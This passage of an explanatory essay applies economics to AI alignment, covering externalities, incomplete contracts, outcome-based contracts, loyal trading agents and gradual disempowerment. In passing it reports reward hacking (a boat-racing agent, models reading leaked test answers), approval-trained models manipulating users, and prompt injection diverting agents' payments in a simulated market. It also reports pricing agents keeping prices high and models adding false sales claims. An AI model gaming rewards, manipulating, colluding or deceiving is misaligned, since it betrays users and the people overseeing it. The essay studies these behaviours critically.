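The owner makes 10 tonnes because that amount maximizes his profit. The combined profit of the two businesses is highest at 6 tonnes, where one more tonne would add as much to his profit as it would cost in lost fish. A ban would make the combined profit lower than it is at either amount.

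If the fishery has a right to bargain and bargaining costs little, the two can solve this themselves. Cutting production from 10 tonnes to 6 costs the works 8 and saves the fishery 16, so any payment from the fishery between 8 and 16 leaves both better off. But if the dye harmed a thousand households instead of one fishery, each would gain only 0.016 from the cut and would rather let the others pay, so the deal would probably never happen. Economists usually suggest a tax instead. Here, a tax of 4 per tonne would make 6 tonnes the owner's most profitable choice.

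Automation can also create an externality by reducing workers' spending. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models firms that sell to the workers they might replace. Suppose ten equal firms share a market, and automating a task saves a firm 3 but cuts workers' spending there by 5. The firm bears only a tenth of the lost spending, so it gains 2.5 while the other nine lose 4.5 between them. If all ten firms automate one task, each saves 3 but loses 5. The problem shrinks if displaced workers find other income or if the owners spend their profits in the same market, but each firm still bears only part of the loss it causes.

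The dye works resembles a machine with an incomplete objective, like the robot in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, because its owner counts dye and leaves out the river. But the economy as a whole isn't maximising any social welfare function that rises with each person's wellbeing, whatever weights the function uses, because at 10 tonnes there is an alternative that both businesses would prefer.

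### What the comparison leaves out

In *Aligned with Whom?*, the economist Anton Korinek and his co-author Avital Balwit (2022) call something an agent whenever it is useful to describe it as pursuing a goal. Companies usually meet this test. If we assume that the dye works seeks profit, we can predict that it will make more dye when the price rises. The description is much less useful for an economy, because no single objective would predict what it does next. Nobody gave the economy an objective, and it contains companies seeking profit, parents who would rather be at home with their children, charities, and governments that want to win the next election.

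Friedrich Hayek thought this was one of its strengths. In a 1945 essay, *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, he argued that the knowledge an economy needs is scattered among people who each know their own circumstances, such as which machine is standing idle or which ship is sailing half empty. In his example, the price of tin rises if a source disappears or somebody finds a profitable new use for the metal. Thousands of manufacturers then use less tin or switch to substitutes, without needing to know which happened. To get the same result, a planner would first have to collect all their knowledge, and Hayek thought much of it could never be turned into statistics.

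Hayek and Russell both think that the relevant information is in people, and that a system has to keep receiving it while it runs. Anyone who wanted to replace markets with a machine and a well-chosen objective would have to answer Hayek. But a price reflects only what somebody pays for, so the price of dye leaves out harm to the river, and the price of tin leaves out harm to the village below the mine. Prices also reflect ability to pay, not just need. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give fair treatment and caring for one's own children as examples of things people care about that can't be fully traded.

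Hayek's argument is therefore a better guide to how we should correct a market than a reason to leave it alone. A regulator who sets the tax on dye has to estimate the harm to the river, which is difficult. But if the tax falls on the pollution, she can leave the owner, who knows his options better than she does, to work out whether the cheapest way to reduce it is to make less dye, filter the water or change the recipe.

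The comparison also leaves out the people who can stop a company. A bakery that sells bad bread loses customers to the bakery next door, its staff can leave, and courts can fine it. Russell's coffee robot has one off switch and a reason to disable it. This difference is a good reply to Hillis where customers and workers have somewhere else to go, but the reply is much weaker for the households downstream of the dye works, because they buy nothing from it. Competition may even make things worse for them, because a works that cleans its waste water has higher costs than a rival that does not.

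Other limits come with size. Russell doubts that markets will sort good AI systems from bad ones, because of externalities and network effects. A service with network effects becomes more valuable as more people use it, so someone who dislikes a social network may stay because her friends are there. The political scientist Robert Axelrod, who took part in the discussion with Hillis, added that a small restaurant will not try to control how restaurants are regulated, but a huge chain can. A company that writes its own rules begins to resemble the robot that disables its switch.

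### Why contracts are incomplete

A company is a closer comparison to a machine than a whole economy is, because it directs its workers partly through contracts. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare a reward function to a contract. The ideal contract would be complete: it would specify what the agent receives for every action in every possible state of the world, so the agent would always have a reason to do what the principal wants. Economists and lawyers have known for decades that people can hardly ever write such a contract.

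One of the paper's examples is an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. It looks complete, but presumably neither side wants the buyer to pay if the peas are rotten, or the farmer to be liable if a hurricane has destroyed the crop. There are several reasons why they might have left such things out:

- They did not think of them.
- Working out and writing down every contingency would cost more than the peas are worth.
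- A court could not check some of the conditions, such as whether the farmer took reasonable care of the field.
- They expect to know more later, and would rather renegotiate or let a judge decide than guess now.
- One of them gains from silence. A farmer whose lorry often breaks down has no wish to start a discussion about late delivery.

Most of these reasons also apply to machines. A designer cannot think of every situation, some of what she wants is beyond any known method of training, and she may plan to improve the reward once she has seen how the machine behaves. OpenAI once trained a program to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points, and the boat went round in circles hitting the same targets without finishing the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think that such gaps between the reward and what the designer wants are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable", and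 that designers should plan for them as people who write contracts do.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that a machine's interests can conflict with people's, just as a human agent's can, even if its only goal is the one its designer gave it. When its stated reward diverges from what people want, the machine does well by that reward at their expense, like an employee who exploits a badly written bonus scheme.

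Economists address some of these gaps by giving ownership to the party whose decisions outside the contract matter most. At the extreme, the principal sells the firm to the agent, who then bears the consequences of everything she does. Similarly, a program that tags photographs on a social network might be rewarded for the size of the network, advertising revenue and the absence of bad publicity, as well as for accurate tags. After Google's software labelled black people as gorillas, all of these measures would probably have reflected some of the offence. But a reward based on the company's returns omits any harm that doesn't reduce them. If the dye works rewarded its software with the whole of its profit, the software would still not be rewarded for protecting the river.

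### Strong pay for what can be measured

Contract theory also shows what can happen when an agent has several tasks. In 1991, the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that tying pay closely to a task that is easy to measure can draw effort away from one that isn't. In their example, a teacher whose pay depends on test scores spends more time on test practice and less on creative problem-solving, which nobody knows how to score reliably.

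The effect of a bonus depends on how strong the incentive is. Suppose that pupils' gain from each task is the square root of the hours the teacher spends on it. She works ten hours on a fixed salary and somewhat longer with a bonus, but the bonus also changes how she divides her time. The figures below are invented for illustration.

| Pay | Hours on test practice | Hours on problem-solving | Measured gain | Total gain to pupils |
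|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed salary | 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| Small bonus for scores | 8 | 3 | 2.83 | 4.56 |
| Large bonus for scores | 11 | 1 | 3.32 | 4.32 |

Test scores rise with every increase in the bonus, so a school that looked only at scores would choose the largest one. But pupils do best with the small bonus. If a small bonus had drawn the teacher further away from problem-solving, a fixed salary would have been best.

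So it can be right not to reward something that is easy to measure. In Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's example of a self-driving car, engineers can easily reward arriving quickly but not letting other drivers merge, so they may have to weaken the reward for speed to get considerate driving. Adding a reward for consideration, which is the usual instinct, leaves the car still mainly optimizing for speed if consideration is measured poorly. The same problem can arise wherever profit is a strong incentive and buyers can't easily judge quality. For example, a garage that pays its mechanics for each repair gives them a reason to report faults that don't exist.

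### How people fill the gaps, and why machines cannot yet

Contracts work surprisingly well considering how incomplete they are. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain this with an example from earlier research on AI safety. A robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room and receives a reward for each box. One day there is a vase in its path, and the robot knocks it over because the reward doesn't account for vases. A woman doing the same job would walk round the vase, even if her contract paid her for each box and didn't cover vases.

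She does this because her contract has implied terms as well as written ones. The implied terms come from the law and from the customs of the people around her. If she breaks the vase, her employer may charge her for it or dismiss her, and other employers may hear about it. She may also feel ashamed. When they make the agreement, her employer knows that he'll forget to mention something and that she will probably work out what it was. She knows that she'll be held to reasonable unwritten duties, such as not breaking things, but not to unreasonable ones, such as finishing the job after he has locked her out. If they disagree, a court can decide.

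None of this happens automatically for a robot. It has no reputation to protect and feels no guilt, and a fine doesn't affect its behavior unless its designer included fines in its reward. The designer can't simply add a rule about vases, because the right action depends on the situation. If the boxes contain equipment that doctors urgently need for injured patients, knocking the vase over is probably right. If the patients believe that the vase is sacred and that breaking it will stop them recovering, it probably isn't.

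Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore propose building machines that can predict which actions a community would condemn and count that condemnation against those actions. This differs from learning one person's preferences, because norms belong to a group. The employer's feelings about the vase may matter less than what people in general would say about someone who broke it.

Their paper sets out a research programme and reports no experiments. Part of the programme looks easier now, because language models have learned a great deal about human norms from text and can usually explain why one should not break a vase. Getting a model to follow those norms when a reward favours breaking them is harder. Some of the models that read leaked answers to pass a test could presumably have identified this as cheating. Norms can also be bad. In a company that punishes anyone who reports safety problems,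 a machine that learned only what its community condemns would learn not to report them.

### Aligned with the operator or with society

A machine could fill every gap as its owner would have wished and still harm other people. Korinek and Balwit call a system directly aligned if its goals are consistent with its operator's, and socially aligned if they are consistent with society's, taking into account everyone the system affects.

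In their example, Mark develops a system that recommends posts to maximise engagement on a social network. It succeeds, and political polarisation rises sharply. Mark finds out and carries on, so the system is directly aligned, because it does what he wants, but not socially aligned. In another version, the polarisation dismays Mark, and the same system fails him too because he gave it too narrow a goal. Better methods of learning what an operator wants would help only in the second case. The dye works resembles the first, since an assistant that perfectly understood its owner would still help him make 10 tonnes.

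It is much harder to say what society wants than what Mark wants. Korinek and Balwit describe an ideal in which society has a complete ranking of all outcomes and runs the system itself, but because of Arrow's theorem they have little hope of finding such a ranking. They settle for a partial one, in which people may generally agree that A is better than both B and C without agreeing which of B and C is better. A system is then socially aligned if it never does something that society generally agrees is worse than an available alternative. Where there is no agreement, the system has no instructions, although society may have agreed to let operators decide for themselves.

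This definition allows a good deal of harm, sometimes rightly. When one company improves its AI system and takes customers from another, the second company suffers a large loss. Most societies allow that as long as the companies obey the law and consumers benefit, so the system can still count as socially aligned. The definition is less helpful with the dye works because, although nearly everyone would agree that poisoning the river for no benefit is wrong, people may well disagree about whether the right amount of dye is 6 tonnes or 8. People disagree in the same way about many of the most important externalities.

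Korinek and Balwit leave such conflicts to governance and distinguish two kinds of failure. In the first, an operator breaks an existing norm, and the remedy is enforcement. In the second, a new technology causes a harm that no norm covers, and society has to create one.

### If economies stop needing people's work

Both remedies depend on people still being able to influence companies and governments. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and his co-authors argue that AI could remove much of this influence without any machine seizing power. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) contrasts such scenarios with older accounts in which AI systems take control suddenly.

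The argument starts from why economies and states serve people as well as they do. Part of the reason is that people vote, buy things and make laws. Another part is that employers need workers who are healthy and willing to turn up, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI systems can do this work better and more cheaply, competition pushes employers and governments to use them, and they need people less. Wages then fall as a share of income, so companies have less reason to make what ordinary people want. A state that gets its revenue from AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens. As AI systems produce more of what people read and watch, they may also make people more willing to hand over decisions. Each change makes the others harder to resist, since people with less money have less political influence, which makes it harder for them to protect the money they have.

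*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* finds the economic part of this argument unconvincing. Even if nobody earns a wage, people will still own the capital and receive the income from it. They can have AI systems invest it for them. If AI systems somehow earned wages too, people could tax those wages at more than 50 per cent. It is also unclear why competition would favour machines that own property, since a person can compete just as well by having machines earn money for her. The essay also expects the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies to see trouble coming, with warnings from truthful AI advisers, and to cooperate to keep control. Because the change would be gradual, there would be time to respond.

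The essay accepts a different danger, that a small number of owners and officials end up with power. It guesses that, if researchers solve the technical problem of alignment, all of humanity losing power is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. The essay calls itself rough notes, and this figure is an opinion.

The reply about ownership is strong against the claim that everybody loses control, but much weaker for people who own little. It also relies on property rights, which protect owners only as well as the state enforces them. Someone who lives entirely on investments can't earn back lost savings as a worker can. In a podcast interview with Robert Wiblin, David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, compares today's owners to the English aristocracy. Before the Industrial Revolution the aristocrats owned the land and had the political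 connections, yet they mostly missed out on the new wealth. He adds that kings who once had absolute power became figureheads. The comparison with kings supports his argument less well, because English kings lost much of their power through civil war and revolution rather than gradually.

Taxation has a similar weakness. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a law paper that considers giving AI systems a corporate form, points out that the gains from automation will flow somewhere and says that the remedies for most kinds of disempowerment will be political. That is surely right, but *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people would be losing political influence just when they needed it.

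Much therefore depends on how far governments listen to people because they need their labour, and how far because people can vote and go to court. Pensioners are a hopeful case. Most no longer work, but many governments treat them well, partly because they vote. However, their countries still depend on workers, who expect to retire one day. Nobody has yet seen what happens to a democracy that doesn't need most of its citizens' labour, so it seems unwise to rely on that need as their main protection.

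### What a specification has to state

Whether someone tries to correct the dye works with a tax, a permit, a contract or new software, they have to settle four things:

- Whose interests count. The fishery is an obvious candidate, but the works also has employees and customers, and the river may flow into another country. If the rule relies on what people would pay for clean water, richer households will count for more.
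- What someone measures. Tonnes of dye are easy to count, while the health of a river is not. A heavy tax on tonnes may lead the owner to make a smaller amount of something more poisonous.
- Who can correct it. If each tonne turns out to cost the fishery 6 rather than 4, the best output is 4 tonnes, and somebody needs both the information and the authority to raise the tax. The owner should not be able to prevent this.
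- What happens in cases nobody foresaw. A chemist may invent a dye that the permit does not mention. The rule could let the works use it until somebody proves harm, forbid it until the owner proves that it is safe, or send the question to a court. If the permit is silent and no court or custom fills the gap, the works will probably just use it.

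## Can contracts and trading agents be tied to what people value?

A garage paid for each repair has a reason to find faults. An outcome-based contract pays the supplier for the result the customer gets, so the same garage might earn its full fee only if the car runs without trouble. A second breakdown would then cost the garage money. If contracts like this could cover learning or friendship as well as cars, companies would profit from what people value without central planning of the economy. But somebody would have to find out what result each customer got, which is difficult.

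### Paying for results

Airlines already buy engine maintenance on these terms. Under "power by the hour" agreements, an airline pays for the time its aircraft can fly and not for parts and labour, so an engine that keeps failing loses the maintenance company money. The Meaning Alignment Institute's *Market Intermediaries*, a proposal from June 2025, also gives examples from health insurance and cloud computing. Some insurers pay hospitals according to how healthy their patients are, and some cloud companies tie part of their price to the share of time their service works. (Joe Edelman, who helped to develop the moral graph, is a co-founder of the institute.)

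The institute's health example, capitation, is weaker than the aircraft one. Under capitation, an insurer pays a doctor a fixed sum for each person on her list. This gives her a reason to keep people well, but she also saves money if she withholds treatment or avoids people who are likely to fall ill. Capitation therefore rewards good health only if somebody also measures it.

According to the institute, outcome-based contracts are common only where three conditions hold:

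- People can easily put a number on the benefit, such as hours in which an aircraft could fly.
- Checking the result costs little compared with what the contract is worth.
- Neither side knows much more than the other about what the product does.

Aircraft maintenance meets all three conditions. An AI assistant for personal use meets none of them, because its benefits differ between users, may take months to appear, and are easier for the company to study than for the user. Even cloud computing is only a partial example. The institute notes that providers know more than their customers, which pushes the industry towards charging for use.

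The list leaves out how much control the supplier has over the result. A commenter on the proposal gave the example of a gym, whose members may not turn up or may live unhealthily the rest of the week. A gym whose fee depended on its members' health would have to charge for that risk or admit only people who were already fit.

### An intermediary for ordinary buyers

The institute thinks AI can extend these contracts to vaguer goods. A language model could interview thousands of people about what they hoped for and what they got, more cheaply than human interviewers could. Under the proposal, this job would go to a market intermediary, an organisation that buys on behalf of many consumers, measures how they fare, and pays suppliers accordingly. The intermediary should use thick models of value so that it records more than clicks and purchases.

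In a podcast interview (The Jim Rutt Show, *Transcript of EP 325*), Edelman imagines an intermediary representing 10,000 people who use the chatbot Claude for learning or personal growth. It offers Anthropic more than the usual price if they learn and grow, and less if they don't. If each subscription were worth $20, negotiating special terms for one person would not be worth a lawyer's time, but the group's contract would be worth $200,000 and could go through the company's ordinary sales department.

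The institute describes five components, using car repair as its example:

- **The assessor** finds out what each driver wants, for instance a car that lasts or one that looks good, and later checks through interviews or data from the car whether the garage provided it.
- **The bundler** groups drivers with similar cars or problems and finds garages that specialise in them.
- **The contract builder** sets a floor price, which the garage receives even if the repair fails, and a ceiling price, which it receives if the repair succeeds.
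- **The central mechanism** gives each group of drivers to a garage, judging by the garages' bids and past results.
- **Working capital financing** lends garages money or insures them while they wait to learn what they have earned.

The gap between floor and ceiling is meant to show how confident a garage is in its repairs. Suppose a garage can choose between a payment band of 300 to 500 and one of 390 to 410. If 90 per cent of its repairs last, the wide band pays 480 on average and the narrow one 408. If only 30 per cent last, the wide band pays 360 and the narrow one 396. Good garages therefore have a reason to choose the wide band and bad ones to avoid it. But a chain with fifty branches can survive a run of bad luck more easily than a mechanic who works alone, so a good small garage might also choose the narrow band, and the financing would have to correct for that.

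The Meaning Alignment Institute said in June 2025 that it would test an intermediary on 200 people that summer. The system would ask participants about their social lives, match them with outings, events and venues, and pass payments to the organisers. The researchers planned to compare how satisfied participants were with how satisfied they would have been making their own plans. In an earlier funding application, the institute had set aside $20,000 for the AI to allocate according to which of the 200 participants' deeper wants were not being met. It also admitted that a group of this size would lack the cheats and opportunists that might ruin such a system at scale.

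The Meaning Alignment Institute reported that the project was funded and under way. In *Looking for testers for a Social App* (August 2025), it invited people to try an app that suggests activities to do with a friend, and promised to add contracts later. By December 2025, it had posted no results in its newsletter, and no published results have come to light since. The public record does not show whether 200 people took part. For now, the case for intermediaries rests on industries that have easily counted results and therefore need intermediaries least.

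### When the supplier can coax the answers

Suppose an intermediary pays a supplier 5 plus 10 times the share of users who report a benefit. Now 60 per cent do, so the supplier earns 5 + 10 × 0.6 = 11. The supplier could spend 1 per user on real help, such as better lessons, or on coaxing users to give good answers, perhaps by reminding them just before the survey how much they have learned.

| What the supplier does | Users who report a benefit | Payment | Left after spending | Left if coaxing brings an expected penalty of 2 |
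|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 60% | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Real help | 75% | 12.5 | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| Coaxing | 90% | 14 | 13 | 11 |

Without an audit, coaxing is the most profitable choice. Real help is more profitable only if the expected penalty for coaxing, which is the chance of getting caught multiplied by the fine, exceeds 13 − 11.5 = 1.5. If audits catch one in ten suppliers who coax, the fine has to exceed 15. That is more than the entire payment of 14, so the intermediary would have to take a deposit in advance or check far more often. If audits catch half of them, a fine of just over 3 is enough.

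Paying more for results makes coaxing harder to deter. If the supplier earns k times the share instead of 10 times, real help adds 0.15k and costs 1, so it pays only when k is above about 6.7. Coaxing adds 0.3k at the same cost, so it beats real help by 0.15k. Doubling k from 10 to 20 therefore raises the penalty needed to offset that advantage from 1.5 to 3. As with the teacher's bonus for test scores, a stronger incentive is useful only if the measure stays accurate when people have more reason to game it.

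The supplier can also raise the share of users who report a benefit by turning away those who do not benefit, which helps nobody. Suppose 60 of its 100 users benefit and it turns away 20 of the other 40. Then 60 of the remaining 80 report a benefit, which is 75 per cent, the same as with real help but without the expense. No survey answer is false, so an audit of the answers finds nothing wrong. Paying for each user served removes the incentive to do this, because the supplier then earns only 80 per cent of 12.5, or 10. The incentive returns if the supplier can fill the empty places with people who are easier to please.

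Edelman's chatbot example is the hardest case. A company that earns more when users report personal growth has a reason to train its model on those reports. In simulations, language models trained on approval have learned to manipulate susceptible users. The open questions Edelman and colleagues list include how to measure benefits in a way that resists manipulation and how to divide the risk between buyers and suppliers.

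### Who audits the intermediary?

Suppliers have a reason to bribe or mislead an intermediary that decides how much they earn. The institute proposes that intermediaries be audited non-profits with no other business, that several compete in each market, and that their assessment methods be open to inspection.

These safeguards are sensible, but they partly work against each other. Competition lets users leave an intermediary that measures badly, but suppliers may also prefer the one that grades most generously. Similarly, before the 2008 financial crisis, bond issuers chose and paid the credit rating agencies, which gave top ratings to many mortgage bonds that later failed. So it matters that users pay the intermediary and that its income does not grow with the scores it awards. Openness can also let suppliers learn the exact survey questions and coach people to answer them.

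One answer is to publish the method but keep the timing and the sample secret. An outside auditor could interview a random group of users again some months later. In the example above, 90 per cent of users said in the survey that they had benefited. If only 75 per cent really had, interviews with 100 users would usually find a share between 66 and 84 per cent, low enough to raise suspicion. Interviewing 100 people would add little to the cost of a contract that covers 10,000.

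Having an auditor ask users works against pressure that wears off, such as a gift voucher for a good review. It fails if the supplier has changed what users believe about their own lives, because they will give the auditor the same answer. The auditor would then need other evidence, such as a test of what users have learned or a comparison with similar people who used something else. For friendship or a sense of meaning, it is hard to think of a test that does not rely on asking people.

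The intermediary's records are a further reason for oversight. The institute's pilot was to record when people feel fulfilled or unfulfilled, how much money they have and who is close to them. An advertiser would pay well for these records. Rules about how well the intermediary measures results would not stop it from selling them, so it would also need a duty to the people whose information it holds.

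### The duty of loyalty

A simpler proposal is to skip the intermediary and give each person an AI agent that is on her side. The law in common-law countries already specifies what this requires. Someone who acts for another person owes her a duty of loyalty, which means acting for her benefit in everything connected with the job. Unless she agrees after learning the relevant facts, the woman's travel agent may not take a commission from the airline, sell her his own plane ticket at a profit, or use what he knows about her plans for himself. If he breaks the duty, a court can make him hand over what he gained, even if she lost nothing.

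As a specification, this rule avoids much of the trouble with written objectives. Nobody has to put the woman's wishes into numbers. The rule identifies the person whose interests count, forbids the conflicts of interest that most often corrupt an agent, and leaves unforeseen cases to a court.

If the duty were applied to software, it would have to fall on the company that provides the program, because a program is not a legal person and cannot pay damages. The company might satisfy the letter of the rule by collecting its customers' consent deep in its terms of service. Nearly all American states have adopted a model law from 1999 under which electronic agents can make binding contracts that no person has reviewed, so Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) slightly overstates the gap when it says that the legal frameworks for AI models that trade for people don't exist yet. But the model law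 does not require the software to serve the person bound by the contract.

A loyal agent can still be incompetent. A travel agent who books the first flight he sees because he never compares prices is careless rather than disloyal, and lawyers treat this as a breach of a separate duty of care. Tests so far have found a good deal of carelessness in trading agents.

### When an agent fails its own user

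People hope that personal agents will make bargaining quick and easy. A restaurant does not list every possible dish and arrangement on its website, and few people will telephone thirty restaurants to ask. Two programs could have that conversation in seconds. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea in a simulated market, where language models acted for up to 100 customers and 300 businesses. The businesses were either Mexican restaurants or contractors. Each customer wanted one to three items at a good price and one or two features, such as live music or outdoor seating.

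A customer's utility was the value of getting everything she asked for, minus the price. The researchers set that value at twice the average price of the items. So if her dishes cost 20 on average, a suitable restaurant that charges 18 gives her a utility of 40 − 18 = 22. One that charges 14 but lacks the live music she wanted gives her 0 − 14 = −14, because a partial match has no value. The agent could learn about the music only by asking.

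The results partly support this hope. When agents had to search for restaurants themselves, those based on the leading commercial models got better results for customers than choosing the cheapest restaurant with the right menu would have. When the market supplied the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. The agents evidently learned something from talking to the businesses that they could not have learned from menus and prices alone.

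But the agents did worse when they had more choice. When search returned 100 businesses instead of three, total utility in the restaurant market fell by 4.3 per cent with GPT-4o, 44 per cent with GPT-5 and 65.4 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, which probably hurt its performance. Most models contacted only a few of the businesses on the longer list, and some contacted worse ones than before.

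The agents also rarely waited to compare offers. They accepted the first proposal in 60 to 100 per cent of cases, and almost never the third. Bansal and colleagues calculate that answering first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage, so a restaurant would gain more from replying faster than from serving better food. An easy fix could be for the market operator to hold all the offers for a minute and deliver them together, though the agent might then favour whichever it read first.

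Some businesses in the simulation tried to deceive the agents by inventing awards or customer reviews, warning of food poisoning elsewhere, or using prompt injection, which means hiding instructions to the agent in a description. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of this. GPT-4o and two smaller open models were vulnerable, and prompt injection often diverted every payment to the dishonest business. These models are about a year old or more, and the differences between them suggest that the weakness is not permanent. The market was also static, so the businesses could not learn from failed attempts as real fraudsters do.

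In December 2025, Anthropic ran a market in real goods for 69 of its employees. It gave each of them $100, and Claude interviewed them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell. Their agents then bargained in an office chat channel without consulting anyone. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and 46 per cent of those asked said they would pay for such a service. The participants were volunteers from the company that makes the model, and they were trading with colleagues for small sums, so nobody had much reason to cheat.

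One man's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned. Anthropic calls this an uncanny guess at his taste, which is true in a sense, but he presumably had no use for a second one, and a ranking of goods leaves that out. An agent that could ask a question before buying would have avoided the mistake, but the experiment didn't allow that. In Project Vend, an earlier experiment, Claude ran a small shop in Anthropic's office and lost money, partly because customers talked it into discounts. A model trained to help whoever is talking to it may have trouble putting the interests of the party it represents first.

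### When every agent serves its user

Better agents would fix most of the failures above, which Bansal and colleagues attribute to the agents' mistakes rather than to conflicting incentives. Other problems would remain even if every agent in the market were perfectly loyal and competent.

In the dye works example, a deal that would benefit everyone can fail even if the agents negotiate at no cost. Cutting production to 6 tonnes would cost the works 8 and save each of a thousand households 0.016. Suppose the agents propose that every household pay 0.012, so that the works receives 12. A household that pays is better off by 0.004, but one that refuses while the others pay is better off by 0.016, so a loyal agent should refuse or claim that its user doesn't mind the pollution. The agents could agree that the deal counts only if everyone signs, but if each household has a 1 per cent chance of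 holding out, the chance that all thousand sign is about 1 in 23,000.

An intermediary could help if its members agreed in advance to accept a majority decision, though it would then be taking over part of a local government's work. The institute argues that personal agents are not enough, because a company such as Google has no reason to manage a billion different contracts worth $20 each. That argument is weaker once the company has its own agents to manage them. Bargaining power is a more convincing reason, since Google can easily do without any one customer, however clever her agent is, but would notice the loss of a large group.

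Loyal agents may also lie to each other. Jim Rutt, the podcast's host, imagines students who want to rent a house for a noisy party from a landlord who wants quiet guests for her neighbours' sake. The students' agent serves them best by hiding the party. Edelman replies that he is more interested in deals where both sides gain from telling the truth. In his example, the owner of an event space near Berlin gives a discount to a group that teaches sustainable farming, because she cares about it and can check the group's history. He accepts that agents would need reputations and ways of vouching for one another, but leaves that work to others. However, a discount for sharing the owner's values also gives people a reason to pretend they share them, just as paying for good survey answers encourages cheating. Reputation and vouching therefore seem to be an essential part of the proposal.

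Another problem is that people with weaker agents can get worse deals. Anthropic ran its market four times in parallel, and in two runs it secretly gave each person either its strongest model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, or the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. People with Opus completed about two more deals on average. For the same item, sellers with Opus got $2.68 more and buyers with Opus paid $2.45 less; the median price was $12. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken bicycle when Opus was selling it and $38 when Haiku was. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference.

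Each agent worked for its user, and much of what one person gained on price another lost. If a buyer and a seller both switch from Haiku to Opus, these estimates imply that the price changes by only $0.23 (2.68 − 2.45), but both have to pay for the better model. Stronger agents are then partly a positional good, like the help with school applications, but not entirely, because some of the extra deals may have been exchanges that weaker agents would have missed.

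The people with weaker agents did not notice. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 means fair to both sides, participants rated Opus's deals at 4.05 and Haiku's at 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 those with Haiku. These numbers are small, but they matter for the idea that competition will keep agents good, because customers can't punish a provider for poor bargaining they never find out about. Loyalty rules could help by requiring providers to publish how their agents perform against others.

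Agents that serve sellers well can harm buyers by keeping prices high together. Suppose two shops each earn 6 a week if both charge a high price and 4 if both charge a low one. If one undercuts the other, it earns 9 for one week, after which both charge the low price. Over three weeks, undercutting yields 9 + 4 + 4 = 17, while keeping the price high yields 18. A pricing agent that looks far enough ahead may therefore keep its price high without contacting its rival, as long as each predicts that the other will respond quickly to a cut. Bansal and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer in which language models that set prices in a simulated market reached prices above the competitive level without instructions to collude. Competition law mostly targets agreements between companies, and agents may keep prices high without one.

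### Competition and honesty

Competition can also encourage sellers to exaggerate. Suppose two honest sellers share 100 customers equally, and one can raise its share to 56 by exaggerating. If its rival does the same, both return to 50 and the customers know less than before. Each seller's agent has served its employer, but a seller that stopped exaggerating alone would fall to 44 customers.

The figure of 56 is close to what El and Zou measured when they trained small language models on the choices of a simulated audience. The table gives their results for sales pitches and campaign messages. In the rows marked "reasons", the model also learned from the audience's comments.

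| Task and model | Trained on | Comparisons won against the original model (%) | Messages with false claims, before (%) | Messages with false claims, after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | Choices | 50.1 | 0.91 | 1.43 |
| Sales, Qwen | Reasons | 50.5 | 0.91 | 1.27 |
| Sales, Llama | Choices | 56.3 | 2.28 | 2.41 |
| Sales, Llama | Reasons | 55.9 | 2.28 | 2.60 |
| Elections, Qwen | Choices | 52.4 | 5.70 | 6.97 |
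| Elections, Qwen | Reasons | 53.0 | 5.70 | 7.23 |
| Elections, Llama | Choices | 54.2 | 5.08 | 6.41 |
| Elections, Llama | Reasons | 54.9 | 5.08 | 6.41 |

False claims became more common in every row. One pitch from a trained model praised a watch case's soft silicone, which the product description did not mention. The increases for sales pitches are small, however. Llama's largest is about three more misleading pitches in a thousand. The paper's abstract sounds more alarming because it sets a 6.3 per cent gain in sales beside a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but the gain comes from the model trained on choices and the rise from the one trained on reasons.

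The sales figures also fit badly with the idea that the models won by lying. After training on choices, Qwen's pitches became over 50 per cent more likely to contain a false claim, but they won hardly any more comparisons. Llama won far more, while its rate of false claims rose by only 6 per cent. Perhaps training on an audience's preferences makes a model less accurate whether or not that helps it to sell. If so, a seller could remove the false claims and lose few sales. The election results look more like a real trade-off, since success and false claims rose together for both models.

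The experiment included no rival companies, so each model's messages competed only with one another. The audience saw only the messages and could not check them. Real customers can return a watch case that turns out not to be silicone, and competitors can point out the lie. Voters have fewer remedies because they cannot take back a vote and may never learn which claims were false. American law already forbids deceptive sales practices. As with the supplier that coaxes survey answers, the ban works only if the expected penalty exceeds the profit from the deception, which in the example of the two sellers is the profit from six customers.

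## What would human-compatible technology mean for work?

Outcome-based contracts and loyal agents would serve people mainly as buyers. Most adults also sell their work, and a tool that gives buyers what they want can make other people's skills worth less. When any driver with a phone can find the address, the passenger gets a cheaper ride and the taxi driver who spent years learning the streets loses income. A human-compatible goal for work therefore has to specify how much the driver's objectives, which include more than pay, count beside the passenger's.

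### Replacing expertise and extending it

In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) call a technology pro-worker if it makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. They argue that expertise earns high pay only if it is both useful and scarce. School crossing guards and air traffic controllers both prevent collisions, but American controllers typically earn about $145,000 and crossing guards around $40,000. The crossing guard's skills are useful but not scarce, because almost anyone can learn them in one to three days.

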